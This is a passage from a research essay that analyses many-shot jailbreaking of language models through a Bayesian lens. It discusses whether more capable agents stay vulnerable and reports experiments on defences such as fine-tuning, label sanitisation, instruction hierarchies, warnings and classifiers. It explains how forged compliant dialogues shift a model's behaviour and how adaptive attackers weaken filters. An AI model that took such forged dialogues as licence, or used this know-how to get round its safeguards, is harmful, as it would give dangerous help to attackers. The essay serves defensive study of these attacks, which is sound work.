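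As in many-shot jailbreaking, the text in the prompt changes the model's posterior about whose words it should continue. As in the malign-prior argument, the adversary exists only as a hypothesis, so an honest user could trigger the failure by asking for something too good for a human to have written. Hubinger and colleagues describe a related worry, "anthropic capture", that is even closer to the malign prior. In this case, the model assigns high probability to a simulation having generated its data, so it predicts what the simulators would do next. They think this depends on how the model represents its "cameras", the processes that collect its data. A model that predicts one specific physical process has no reason to give weight to simulated cameras, whereas one that covers every possible source of its data, as Solomonoff's predictor does, will include simulators.

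The many-shot experiments support only the premise these worries share, that text in the context can change which author a model imitates. They don't show that an unusually good text makes a model imitate a hostile author. Hubinger and colleagues are also unsure whether fine-tuned chat models are still predictors in the relevant sense. Fine-tuning may only select some of the predictions a pretrained model can make, or it may turn the model into a different kind of system that their proposed safeguards would not cover.

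### Why greater capability might not help

A superintelligent agent would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and would plan and act in addition to answering questions. One reason to expect it to be vulnerable is that the prompt-length theorem depends on the weight of the bad component, how bad that component is and how easily its text can be told apart from the rest, but not on the agent's capability. If an agent meets the theorem's conditions, some prompt will make it misbehave, however intelligent it is.

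But capability may affect whether an agent meets the conditions. The theorem concerns a component of the agent's own behaviour, not a belief. A superintelligent agent would surely give some probability to the existence of assistants that comply with harmful requests, because they do exist, but it might never behave like one itself. The theorem would then apply to its predictions about other assistants but not to its actions.

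Better learning could make a model more vulnerable to the attack. Llama 3.1 8B seems to draw far less evidence from each example than an ideal Bayesian would, and such inefficiency may explain some of the resistance of present models. A more capable model that used all the evidence, but still took the dialogues at face value, could fail after only a few of them.

The size comparison by Anil and colleagues fits this concern, since larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from harmful examples. Every model in that comparison had gone through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, so this training did not cancel out the effect of size. Doubling the exponent can make the attack far shorter. But these models all came from one developer in 2023, and in an older family the exponent rose with size on only some tasks. The trend may not extend to systems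 that reason at length before they answer.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers far less often than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Zaremba and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning models usually resisted a many-shot attack on math problems better when they used more computation. But Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B adopted undesirable personas after fewer examples than Llama 3.1 8B did.

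These findings may all be correct. The two Llama models come from the same family, so they differ mainly in size. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also differ from Llama 3.1 8B in developer and safety training, and their developers knew about the attack before releasing them. A company's strongest model may resist better because the company worked harder on its safety, even if greater capability alone would have made it more vulnerable. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to vary size and reasoning time within one family, keep the safety training the same and measure the whole curve.

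Agents also read more text from strangers than chatbots do. An agent that books travel or repairs software takes in web pages, emails and messages from other programs, so an attacker can reach it without an account. A stranger's text is only part of what the agent reads, though, and the agent's record of good conduct in the same context counts as evidence for the safe mode. In Zhang and colleagues' image tests, about three benign demonstrations offset one harmful one. But this protection depends on the record being good. If a long-running agent has given in to a few harmful requests, its memory contains real examples of compliance, so suspecting forgery won't protect it.

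### Working out who wrote the evidence

A far more capable agent should be better at recognising a forged conversation, and once it suspects that someone forged the whole prompt, the dialogues can shift its beliefs about the assistant only so far. A human forger might also be unable to write replies as good as a superintelligent assistant's, and the agent could notice the difference. Hubinger and colleagues point out that some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, anyone with a computer can check proposed factors of the number RSA-2048 by multiplying them, but finding the factors is extremely hard. The agent's advantage shrinks if the attacker has an AI of similar ability, and it disappears when the answers are too simple to reveal any skill. One-word answers to personality questions, which anyone can forge, shifted Claude 2.0's behaviour almost completely.

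Recognising the forgery may not be enough to resist the attack. Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor that correctly concludes that the text before it is a prompt and not a real document. It might then predict how the person who wrote it would have continued the prompt. After hundreds of invented compliant replies, the continuation would presumably be another one.

Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model that knows it is reading a prompt but answers as if the text had really appeared in its training data. They expect developers to want this even if they don't care about safety, because a model that only writes longer prompts is useless. But many-shot jailbreaking exploits this habit of taking the prompt at face value, so commercial pressure could preserve the weakness even in models that can recognise the attack. A developer could avoid this by training a model to accept invented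 facts and tasks from a prompt, but not an invented record of its own conduct.

Many-shot jailbreaking may not depend on the model's judgement about who wrote the examples. Chen and colleagues describe it as implicit optimisation, in which the examples adjust the model's computation somewhat as training would. If so, an agent could identify the forgery in its explicit reasoning while the examples still shifted its behaviour. It would need a way to act on its conclusion before the shift affected its answer. Results on math problems suggest that extra reasoning might provide one, but those models were told explicitly which text to ignore.

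### Agents with values of their own

People seldom decide whether to help with a crime by reading transcripts of what others in their job have done. A superintelligent agent might likewise have stable aims that no conversation can change. It could accurately predict a corrupt assistant's next reply in a story without adopting that assistant's aims. The posterior over modes would then affect what the agent expects to read but not what it is willing to do. This seems to me the best reason to think the attack will not carry over to such agents.

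It is unclear whether developers will build such agents. Current assistants take part of their character from the conversation, and users rely on this when they ask for a different tone or role. An agent that chooses its actions by predicting what it will do next would remain vulnerable. Hubinger and colleagues also note that when a model believes it is predicting its own output, whatever it writes makes the prediction correct. Refusal and compliance would then be equally accurate predictions, and a forged record of the agent's past behaviour could determine which it chooses.

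Some proposed agents are designed to infer their values from evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, an agent watches a teacher and works out what the teacher wants. The commenter who discussed late-acting hostile hypotheses warns that anyone who can corrupt such an agent's predictions about its teacher can corrupt its goals. The adversaries in that discussion are distant aliens, but an ordinary attacker could exploit the same dependence by supplying fake demonstrations. A more capable agent would learn the wrong values faster if it trusted the demonstrations. The commenter suggests relying less on periods about which the agent's hypotheses disagree. This might also limit what an attacker could gain from a batch of strange examples.

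Fixed values do not guarantee that an agent is safe. The values might be bad, and an agent with good values could still be misled about the facts, such as whom a request would harm. But that would be a different attack from many-shot jailbreaking, because the attacker would have to convince a well-meaning agent that a dangerous project was harmless, and many unrelated compliant replies are poor evidence for that.

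### Limits on real attackers and real designs

The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists, but a real attacker has to write one that fits in the context window. Windows have grown quickly, and Anil and colleagues cite one of 10 million tokens. Their longest prompts for forbidden requests used about 340 tokens per dialogue, so a window of that size could hold about 29,000 dialogues, more than 140 times as many as they tested. Under a power law with no floor, the increase would cut the NLL to about a twelfth of its former value if the exponent were 0.5, but only to about 60% if it were 0.1. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the measurements.

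Attackers can have a model write the dialogues, as the researchers did. An attacker may not know enough to provide examples on the topic they want help with, such as a biological weapon. Anil and colleagues think this may not stop the attack, because varied examples about other topics often worked too. They suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could become a "universal" jailbreak. This is uncertain, because leaving out the target topic usually weakened the attack in their tests. Compliance is also of little use to the attacker if the model doesn't know the answer.

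Whether future agents share the weakness could depend more on their design than on the length of their prompts. Today's chat models receive the user's words and their own earlier replies as one sequence of tokens, separated by role labels. An agent could instead keep a record of its own actions that users can't write to. Ackerman and Panickssery argue that many-shot jailbreaking is a general feature of language models that are large enough and have long enough context windows, and that it doesn't depend on a particular prompt format or training method. Similar results on models from several developers support this claim for present models. But all of those models read a single stream of text, so we can't infer from the results how an agent with a separate record would behave.

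### The cruxes

The disagreement about superintelligent agents is largely about whether an agent behaves as it predicts the assistant in the text would. Researchers could test this by giving a model a long many-shot prompt and asking what the assistant in the dialogues would do next. In a separate run with the same prompt, they could make the harmful request directly. If predicted compliance rises with the number of shots while the model's own compliance stays flat, the model can learn about the harmful assistant without acting like it. If the gap between the two were wider in more capable models with the same safety training, that would be good evidence that capability helps models resist the attack.

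The answer also depends on whether a model can keep learning from useful examples while it stops learning from harmful ones. Anil and colleagues suspect that both kinds of learning use the same internal mechanisms. If they do, developers who want agents to pick up new tasks quickly will also tend to make them more vulnerable, and the exponents for harmless and harmful tasks would rise together across a family of models. If training can instead push the exponent for harmful tasks towards zero while the exponent for harmless tasks keeps rising, the trend that Anil and colleagues found in the Claude 2.0 family need not continue.

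People who agree on both points may still disagree about how strong the attackers will be. A superintelligent agent could probably recognise most dialogues forged by humans, but other AI systems may write much of what it reads. Some of those systems could be copies of the agent, able to write dialogues in its exact style and test them in private first. Skill at spotting forgeries would give the agent little protection against such an attacker, and it would have to rely on values that the dialogues cannot change or on a record that the attacker cannot write to.

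## Defences the Bayesian account suggests, and how they performed

According to the log-odds equation, a developer can protect a model by lowering the prior, reducing the evidence in each shot, or adding evidence for the safe mode. Limiting prompt length would also help, but Anil et al. and Zhang et al. both consider it undesirable because it would make the model less useful. The developer can also leave the posterior unchanged and use a separate system to filter what reaches the user.

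### Lowering the prior

Safety training makes refusals more likely before the model has seen any examples. Anil and colleagues tracked the power law for insults during supervised training, in which a model imitates good answers, and during reinforcement learning. They also tracked deceptive requests during reinforcement learning. The intercept rose in each case, but the exponent did not fall. (One of their captions says that training lowers the intercept, but their text describes a rise, and only a rise fits the lower chance of harmful answers that they report.)

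Reinforcement learning can also change how strongly a model concentrates its probability on a few answers, and this alone could raise the NLL of rare answers. The researchers tested this by rescaling the model's probabilities, which moved the intercept much less than the training had.

Training on the attack itself gave much the same result. The researchers built a dataset in which one to ten example dialogues came before a final question. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, but the model was always trained to give a harmless final answer. They trained the model on up to about a billion tokens, then tested it with up to 30 shots. The intercept had risen, but the exponent had barely changed. Reinforcement learning on attacks of up to ten shots, using a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, also left the exponent unchanged,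 and the floor K did not change noticeably.

After the supervised training, harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely, although harmless examples no longer made harmless answers more likely. The training had strengthened the model's default towards harmless answers without teaching it to ignore harmful examples, as one would expect if training lowers the prior on harmful behaviour and leaves the evidence from each example unchanged.

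A higher intercept does not exactly match a lower prior, though. In the two-mode model, a prior 100 times lower adds 4.6 to the NLL at every prompt length well short of the threshold, whereas a higher intercept multiplies the NLL by a constant. The two effects are hard to tell apart over a short range of prompt lengths. Suppose the NLL falls from 280 to 250 over the lengths tested, and training raises the starting value to 310. The final value would be 280 if training added a constant and 277 if it multiplied the NLL by a constant.

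Arora and colleagues used small models to test which part of their Bayesian formula changes in training. They pretrained the models on the five hidden concepts of the GINC data, fine-tuned them on one concept, and fitted the formula again. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning changed the priors greatly but left the models' knowledge of each concept largely intact, so examples in the prompt could still bring back a disfavoured concept. With more fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured concept. Larger models needed more data before this happened.

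Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, had a deeper effect, reducing the probabilities that the models gave to correct continuations within each concept. If DPO made harmful answers less likely even in the harmful mode, it could limit the attack at any prompt length. But it also made the models worse at the concept it was supposed to favour. The Bayesian formula fitted less well after DPO, with an average error of 0.085, up from 0.028 after pretraining alone, so the formula's parameters are harder to interpret.

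Arora and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version had lower fitted priors for harmful requests and for all three undesirable personality traits, but in both versions the posterior for the unsafe behaviour levelled off at a high value as examples accumulated. The researchers suggest that chat training may use too little computation, compared with pretraining, to change more than the prior. The comparison covers only one pair of models. The division between prior and evidence is also approximate, because the formula fitted harmful requests less closely than personality questions.

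To see how much protection a lower prior gives, suppose training cuts the initial probability of a one-word harmful answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million. The table shows how many shots an attacker then needs for a 50% chance of that answer. The power laws have no floor, and C is set to match the two initial probabilities.

| How the attack grows with the number of shots | Shots needed before | Shots needed after | Increase |
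|---|---|---|---|
| Steady evidence of 0.1 per shot | 92 | 138 | 1.5 times |
| Total evidence equal to the square root of the number of shots | 85 | 191 | 2.25 times |
| Power law with an exponent of 0.5 | 177 | 397 | 2.25 times |
| Power law with an exponent of 0.25 | 31,200 | 157,800 | 5.1 times |

With steady evidence, the extra 46 dialogues add about 16,000 tokens at the length used against Claude 2.0, which is a small part of a modern context window. The same training helps far more if the exponent is low, but the attack would then have been slow even without the training.

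Anil and colleagues think a higher intercept might be enough to protect a deployed model with a limited context window. They doubt this protection will last, because an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining many-shot jailbreaking with other jailbreaks.

### Reducing the evidence in each shot

A lower exponent would give more lasting protection, and Ackerman and Panickssery report achieving one with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by combining two methods. One was input sanitisation, in which the software hosting the model removes genuine role labels from any text a user submits, so invented replies no longer carry the assistant's real label.

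The other defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. These included many-shot prompts that ended with a proper response, either a refusal or an answer without an insult. Half of these prompts used genuine role labels, and half put the whole invented conversation inside the user's message with made-up labels. The researchers added ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's normal abilities.

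They then tested the model on three sets of forbidden requests and one set of questions meant to draw insults. Two other language models judged the replies to the longest prompts, which had up to 48 shots. The table shows the percentage of inappropriate replies, with a range where the judges disagreed.

| Test | Original model | Labels removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
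| Forbidden requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Forbidden requests, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

Removing the labels stopped nearly all harmful answers to forbidden requests, but the model still insulted users more than half the time. Fine-tuning worked against both the harmful answers and the insults.

The researchers also measured how much the logarithm of the NLL changed with each doubling of the number of shots. For insults, this slope was −0.013 in the original model, with or without the labels. It was +0.001 after fine-tuning and +0.005 when fine-tuning was combined with label removal. A positive slope means that additional shots make an insult slightly less likely. With the labels removed, the intercept for insults was 0.37 both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning changed the slope but not the intercept, the opposite of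 what Anil and colleagues found.

The first set of forbidden requests was an exception. Its slope was still −0.011 after fine-tuning, so longer prompts still made the attack more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that it would start to succeed at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which is about four times the context window they used.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier results to the made-up labels in their training data. They report that without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length may be another reason. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to 10 shots and tested up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 65 shots and tested no more than 48. Because their model was trained on attacks as long as any in the test, it might resist prompts of those lengths but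 still fail against one with 500 shots. They acknowledge that the slope could change in longer prompts, and suggest that training on longer attacks might then help.

Input sanitisation may also work less well on larger models. If anything, unfamiliar labels made the attack on Claude 2.0 more effective, and Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model simply had trouble following a conversation with new labels.

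Fine-tuning did little harm to the model's other abilities. The model was as good as before at learning, from examples alone, to label each digit in a row of ones and zeros as odd or even. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, and its score on a standard conversation test fell only from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. The clearest decline was in long, friendly conversations, where the judges preferred the original model's replies in 52% to 59% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%.

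So a model can apparently stop learning from most harmful examples and still learn from useful ones, which Anil and colleagues had expected to be difficult. But the digit test is a narrow measure of useful learning, and the training data contained number puzzles that may have helped preserve this skill.

Ackerman and Panickssery tried another method, training the model to predict some of the invented assistant's replies as well as the proper final response, hoping to sharpen the distinction between real and fake turns. This flattened the slopes and worked very well against the attack, but they decided not to pursue it because it meant training the model on harmful answers, which they judged too risky.

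### Training on provenance

If the model could identify who wrote each dialogue, it might give less weight to the invented ones. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to supply this information inside the network by adding one pattern of activations to the user's tokens and another to the assistant's. In a practice task, the model learned to pick out the assistant's tokens perfectly, but this did not carry over at all to refusing many-shot requests. None of their experiments with such patterns reliably improved on fine-tuning alone. This negative result comes from one small model, but it fits the view that a model can identify who wrote a text and still continue its pattern.

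Developers more often teach provenance through an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources that may tell a model what to do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the usual order as the developer's system instructions, then the user's instructions, then the output of tools such as web search. Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow the higher source when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising this ordering, and counts a jailbreak as a failure of the hierarchy if it produces behaviour that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction.

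Researchers have since tried several ways of making models follow the hierarchy more reliably. According to *IH-Benchmark*, these include adding each token's source to the model's internal representation of that token, and training models to ignore instructions inside data. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a training dataset for frontier models. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about how a user's prompt relates to higher-priority instructions before it answers. The training tasks contain system and user instructions that either agree or conflict, and their answers can be checked automatically. The training improved performance on conflicting instructions by about 20 percentage points and reduced the success of jailbreaks and prompt injections by up to 20 points, although the tasks did not cover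 these attacks.

The hierarchy is still unreliable. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations in which commercial models failed to follow it, and argues that a model can give a user's request too much weight internally. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends further training so that users cannot redefine a model's role or switch off its refusals.

This training may not transfer well to many-shot jailbreaking. A hierarchy resolves conflicts between instructions, but the invented dialogues can show an assistant misbehaving without instructing the model to do the same. The model would have to treat a long run of examples as an implied instruction from whoever supplied them, and recognise that this source has no authority to change its safety rules.

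The usual ranking also does not include the assistant's own earlier replies, so it does not protect against fake ones sent under the assistant's label. A developer could record which replies the model actually wrote and mark all others as supplied by the user. This would be more reliable than asking the model to judge authorship from style, but the model would still have to learn not to treat the marked replies as permission.

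If jailbreaks succeed less often after hierarchy training, the training may have reduced the evidence per shot or only lowered the prior. To tell which, researchers would need to plot the NLL against the number of shots before and after training, with the same dialogues under different source labels.

### Adding evidence for the safe mode

Refusals in the prompt should count as evidence for the safe mode. Anil and colleagues preceded a 205-shot attack about deception with examples of Claude 2.0 refusing 20 harmful questions, but the rate of harmful answers fell only from 61% to 54%.

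The 20 refusals lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 0.29, or 0.014 each. In the main results for deception, each harmful example between 128 and 205 shots raised the log-odds by about 0.012. One refusal therefore cancelled roughly one late harmful example, as simple counting would predict. The two experiments had somewhat different success rates at 205 shots, so the agreement may be partly luck. If the one-to-one ratio holds, a defender needs about as many examples as the attacker, and Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to adjust the defence to the length of each attack.

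A written warning worked much better. Before the attack, the researchers added a paragraph telling the model that the coming question might be a trick, that it should consider the intent, and that it could refuse. They added a short reminder after the question. The rate of harmful answers fell to 2%, and the warning worked about as well against shorter attacks.

On the log-odds scale, that is a reduction of 4.3. At the measured rate, about 300 refusals would be needed for the same effect. Counting evidence cannot explain such a large difference. The warning may lead the model to interpret all the dialogues differently, by making a trick a likely explanation for them. It also instructs the model to be careful, which the model could do without changing its view of who wrote the dialogues.

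Anil and colleagues tested the warning on one model and one category of request, against an attack that had not been adapted to it. They did not determine how the warning affects ordinary use, where reading it before every question might make a model refuse too often.

Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of performance loss from benign examples. They added eight to every prompt and tested several multimodal models on ordinary tasks such as reading diagrams and solving visual mathematics problems. The average score fell from 79.1 to 76.8 for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and from 59.2 to 56.1 for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B.

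To reduce this drawback, the researchers add benign examples only when a prompt looks suspicious. A small classifier scores each prompt by how likely it is to cause harm. The system leaves low-scoring prompts unchanged, refuses those with very high scores, and inserts benign examples just before the final question in the rest. The researchers trained the two thresholds to balance safety against usefulness.

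The next table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B in the text tests, where the attacker used eight harmful demonstrations. Each defence that used benign examples added five.

| Defence | Harmful answers | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 72.1 |
| Refusal examples in every prompt | 41.0% | 71.6 |
| Benign examples in every prompt | 36.5% | 70.3 |
| Benign examples only when the classifier is unsure, with refusal of the riskiest prompts | 24.4% | 71.5 |

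The selective defence cut the rate of harmful answers by more than half and lowered scores on ordinary tasks by only 0.6 points. Replies took about 13% longer. When the researchers switched off the outright refusals, the rate of harmful answers was 30.1%, so most of the improvement came from the added examples.

This version did better than adding benign examples to every prompt, which is odd because adding them to fewer prompts cannot by itself give more protection against the attack. The two versions probably used different examples, since those in the "every prompt" version came with adversarially altered images. The table is therefore good evidence that the whole system works, but it does not isolate the benefit of adding examples selectively.

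Each refusal example here lowered the log-odds by about 0.10, roughly seven times as much as in the test on Claude 2.0. There were far fewer harmful examples to outweigh, and the same number of refusals may have a larger effect in a short prompt. The order may also matter, because Anil and colleagues put their refusals before the harmful dialogues, while Zhang and colleagues put safe examples after the user's context. Some models give much more weight to recent coin tosses than to older ones, and they may treat dialogues the same way. Moving the same refusals from the beginning to the end of a long attack would test this.

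The selective defence became less effective when the harmful examples covered more topics. In an illustration with two categories of harm, it prevented an unsafe answer, but with four categories none of the defences did. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a fixed set of benign examples must outweigh more evidence when the harmful examples overlap less. Zhang and colleagues suggest matching the benign examples to the categories in the prompt, though this would require a more complex classifier that uses more compute.

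### Deciding outside the model

The defences described so far try to keep the model from writing a harmful answer, but a separate classifier can block the request or the answer. If the model complies with probability p, and an output classifier misses a fraction m of harmful answers, the user receives a harmful answer with probability p × m. This probability cannot exceed m, however many dialogues the attacker adds, as long as the added dialogues do not change m.

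A classifier that reads only the answer satisfies this condition most easily, because it never sees the dialogues. But some answers are harmful only in context. For example, a list of quantities may mean nothing without the question. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can catch such cases, but the dialogues might influence it too if it is a language model.

Zhang and colleagues use a classifier that reads the input. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, it missed 3.3% of the harmful ones and flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones at its default setting. A stricter setting missed none but flagged 9.1% of the harmless inputs.

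When harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged requests are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. At the default setting, the classifier would catch about 97 of them and flag about 2,400 harmless ones, so 96% of the flagged requests would be harmless. This is a reason to respond to a moderate score with something milder than refusal, as the selective defence does.

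The selective defence is also only as reliable as its classifier. In the standard test, it cut the rate of harmful answers to text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B from 53.1% to 24.4%. When Zhang and colleagues simulated attackers who adapted to the classifier, the rate rose to as much as 45.2%, so an adaptive attacker could remove most of the protection. A classifier trained to be more robust lowered that rate to 39.2%.

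Larger classifiers trained for specific dangers have done better. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system at Anthropic that checks inputs and outputs. They trained the classifiers on synthetic text generated from written rules about what is allowed. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4% against the protected one. The system refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23.7% more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that requires less computation, judges each answer in the context of the conversation, and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

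These overall rates do not show how the classifiers' errors change with the number of shots. The rules also focus on dangerous knowledge, such as how to make chemical weapons. A classifier for chemical weapons would not stop a many-shot prompt from making a model insult people or give narcissistic answers to personality questions. To prevent those behaviours, a developer needs either a broader classifier, which would raise more false alarms, or a change to the model itself.

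### Deferring when the leading hypotheses disagree

Another defence, suggested by work on idealised learners, is to ask for help when plausible hypotheses recommend different actions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a Bayesian imitator that learns to act like a trusted demonstrator. It ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by posterior probability. A hypothesis belongs to the leading group if its probability is at least a fraction c of the combined probability of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it.

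For each possible action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask the demonstrator to act:

P(ask) = 1 − Σ over actions x of [lowest P(x | h) among the leading hypotheses h]

For example, suppose one leading hypothesis gives refusal a probability of 90% and compliance 10%, and another gives them 30% and 70%. The imitator then refuses with probability 30%, complies with probability 10% and asks for help with probability 60%.

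If the true hypothesis is in the leading group, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis is very likely to stay in the group if c is small enough compared with its prior probability. They also prove that requests for help become rare as the imitator learns.

This rule suits the hostile hypotheses of the malign prior. In the earlier example, these held 80% of the weight and the true hypothesis held 20%. With c at 0.01, both would be in the leading group, so the imitator would ask for help as soon as their predictions diverged. The demonstrator's response would then count against the hostile hypotheses.

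The rule is less helpful if an attacker writes the data. Suppose the two-mode model has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and evidence of 0.1 per shot, the safe mode always refuses, the harmful mode always complies, and c is 1 in 1,000.

| Length of the prompt | Leading hypotheses | Response to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 23 shots | Safe | Refuse |
| About 23 to 161 shots | Safe and harmful | Ask for help |
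| More than about 161 shots | Harmful | Comply |

Deferring raises the number of shots at which the imitator fails from about 92 to 161, but an attacker can still supply that many. A smaller c raises the number further but makes the imitator ask for help more often. If c is 1 in a million, the safe mode stays in the leading group until about 230 shots, but the harmful mode is also in the group from the start, so the imitator asks for help with every harmful request.

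The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the data about the demonstrator's behaviour comes from the demonstrator. Under that assumption, the posterior of the true hypothesis is unlikely to fall far below its prior. An attacker who can invent the demonstrator's actions can push that posterior as low as they like.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator updates its hypotheses only on actions the demonstrator took. It treats everything else in its history as context that may affect what the demonstrator would do next. If a chatbot could maintain this separation, the invented dialogues would no longer count directly as evidence for the harmful mode. Some hypotheses might still predict that the demonstrator complies after reading 200 compliant replies. The imitator would then ask the demonstrator for help, and if the demonstrator refused, the refusal would count against those hypotheses. So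 deferring to the demonstrator could work against many-shot jailbreaking, but only if the attacker cannot alter the record of the demonstrator's actions.

It would also need a demonstrator who is available to answer. A company could send uncertain cases to human reviewers, or have the model refuse them, which would be quicker but would teach the model nothing new. No one can calculate a posterior over all the hypotheses implicit in a large neural network, but several separately trained models could stand in for the leading hypotheses, and a disagreement between them could trigger a review. This would fail if the same dialogues shifted all the models towards the harmful answer, because the models would then agree and trigger no review.
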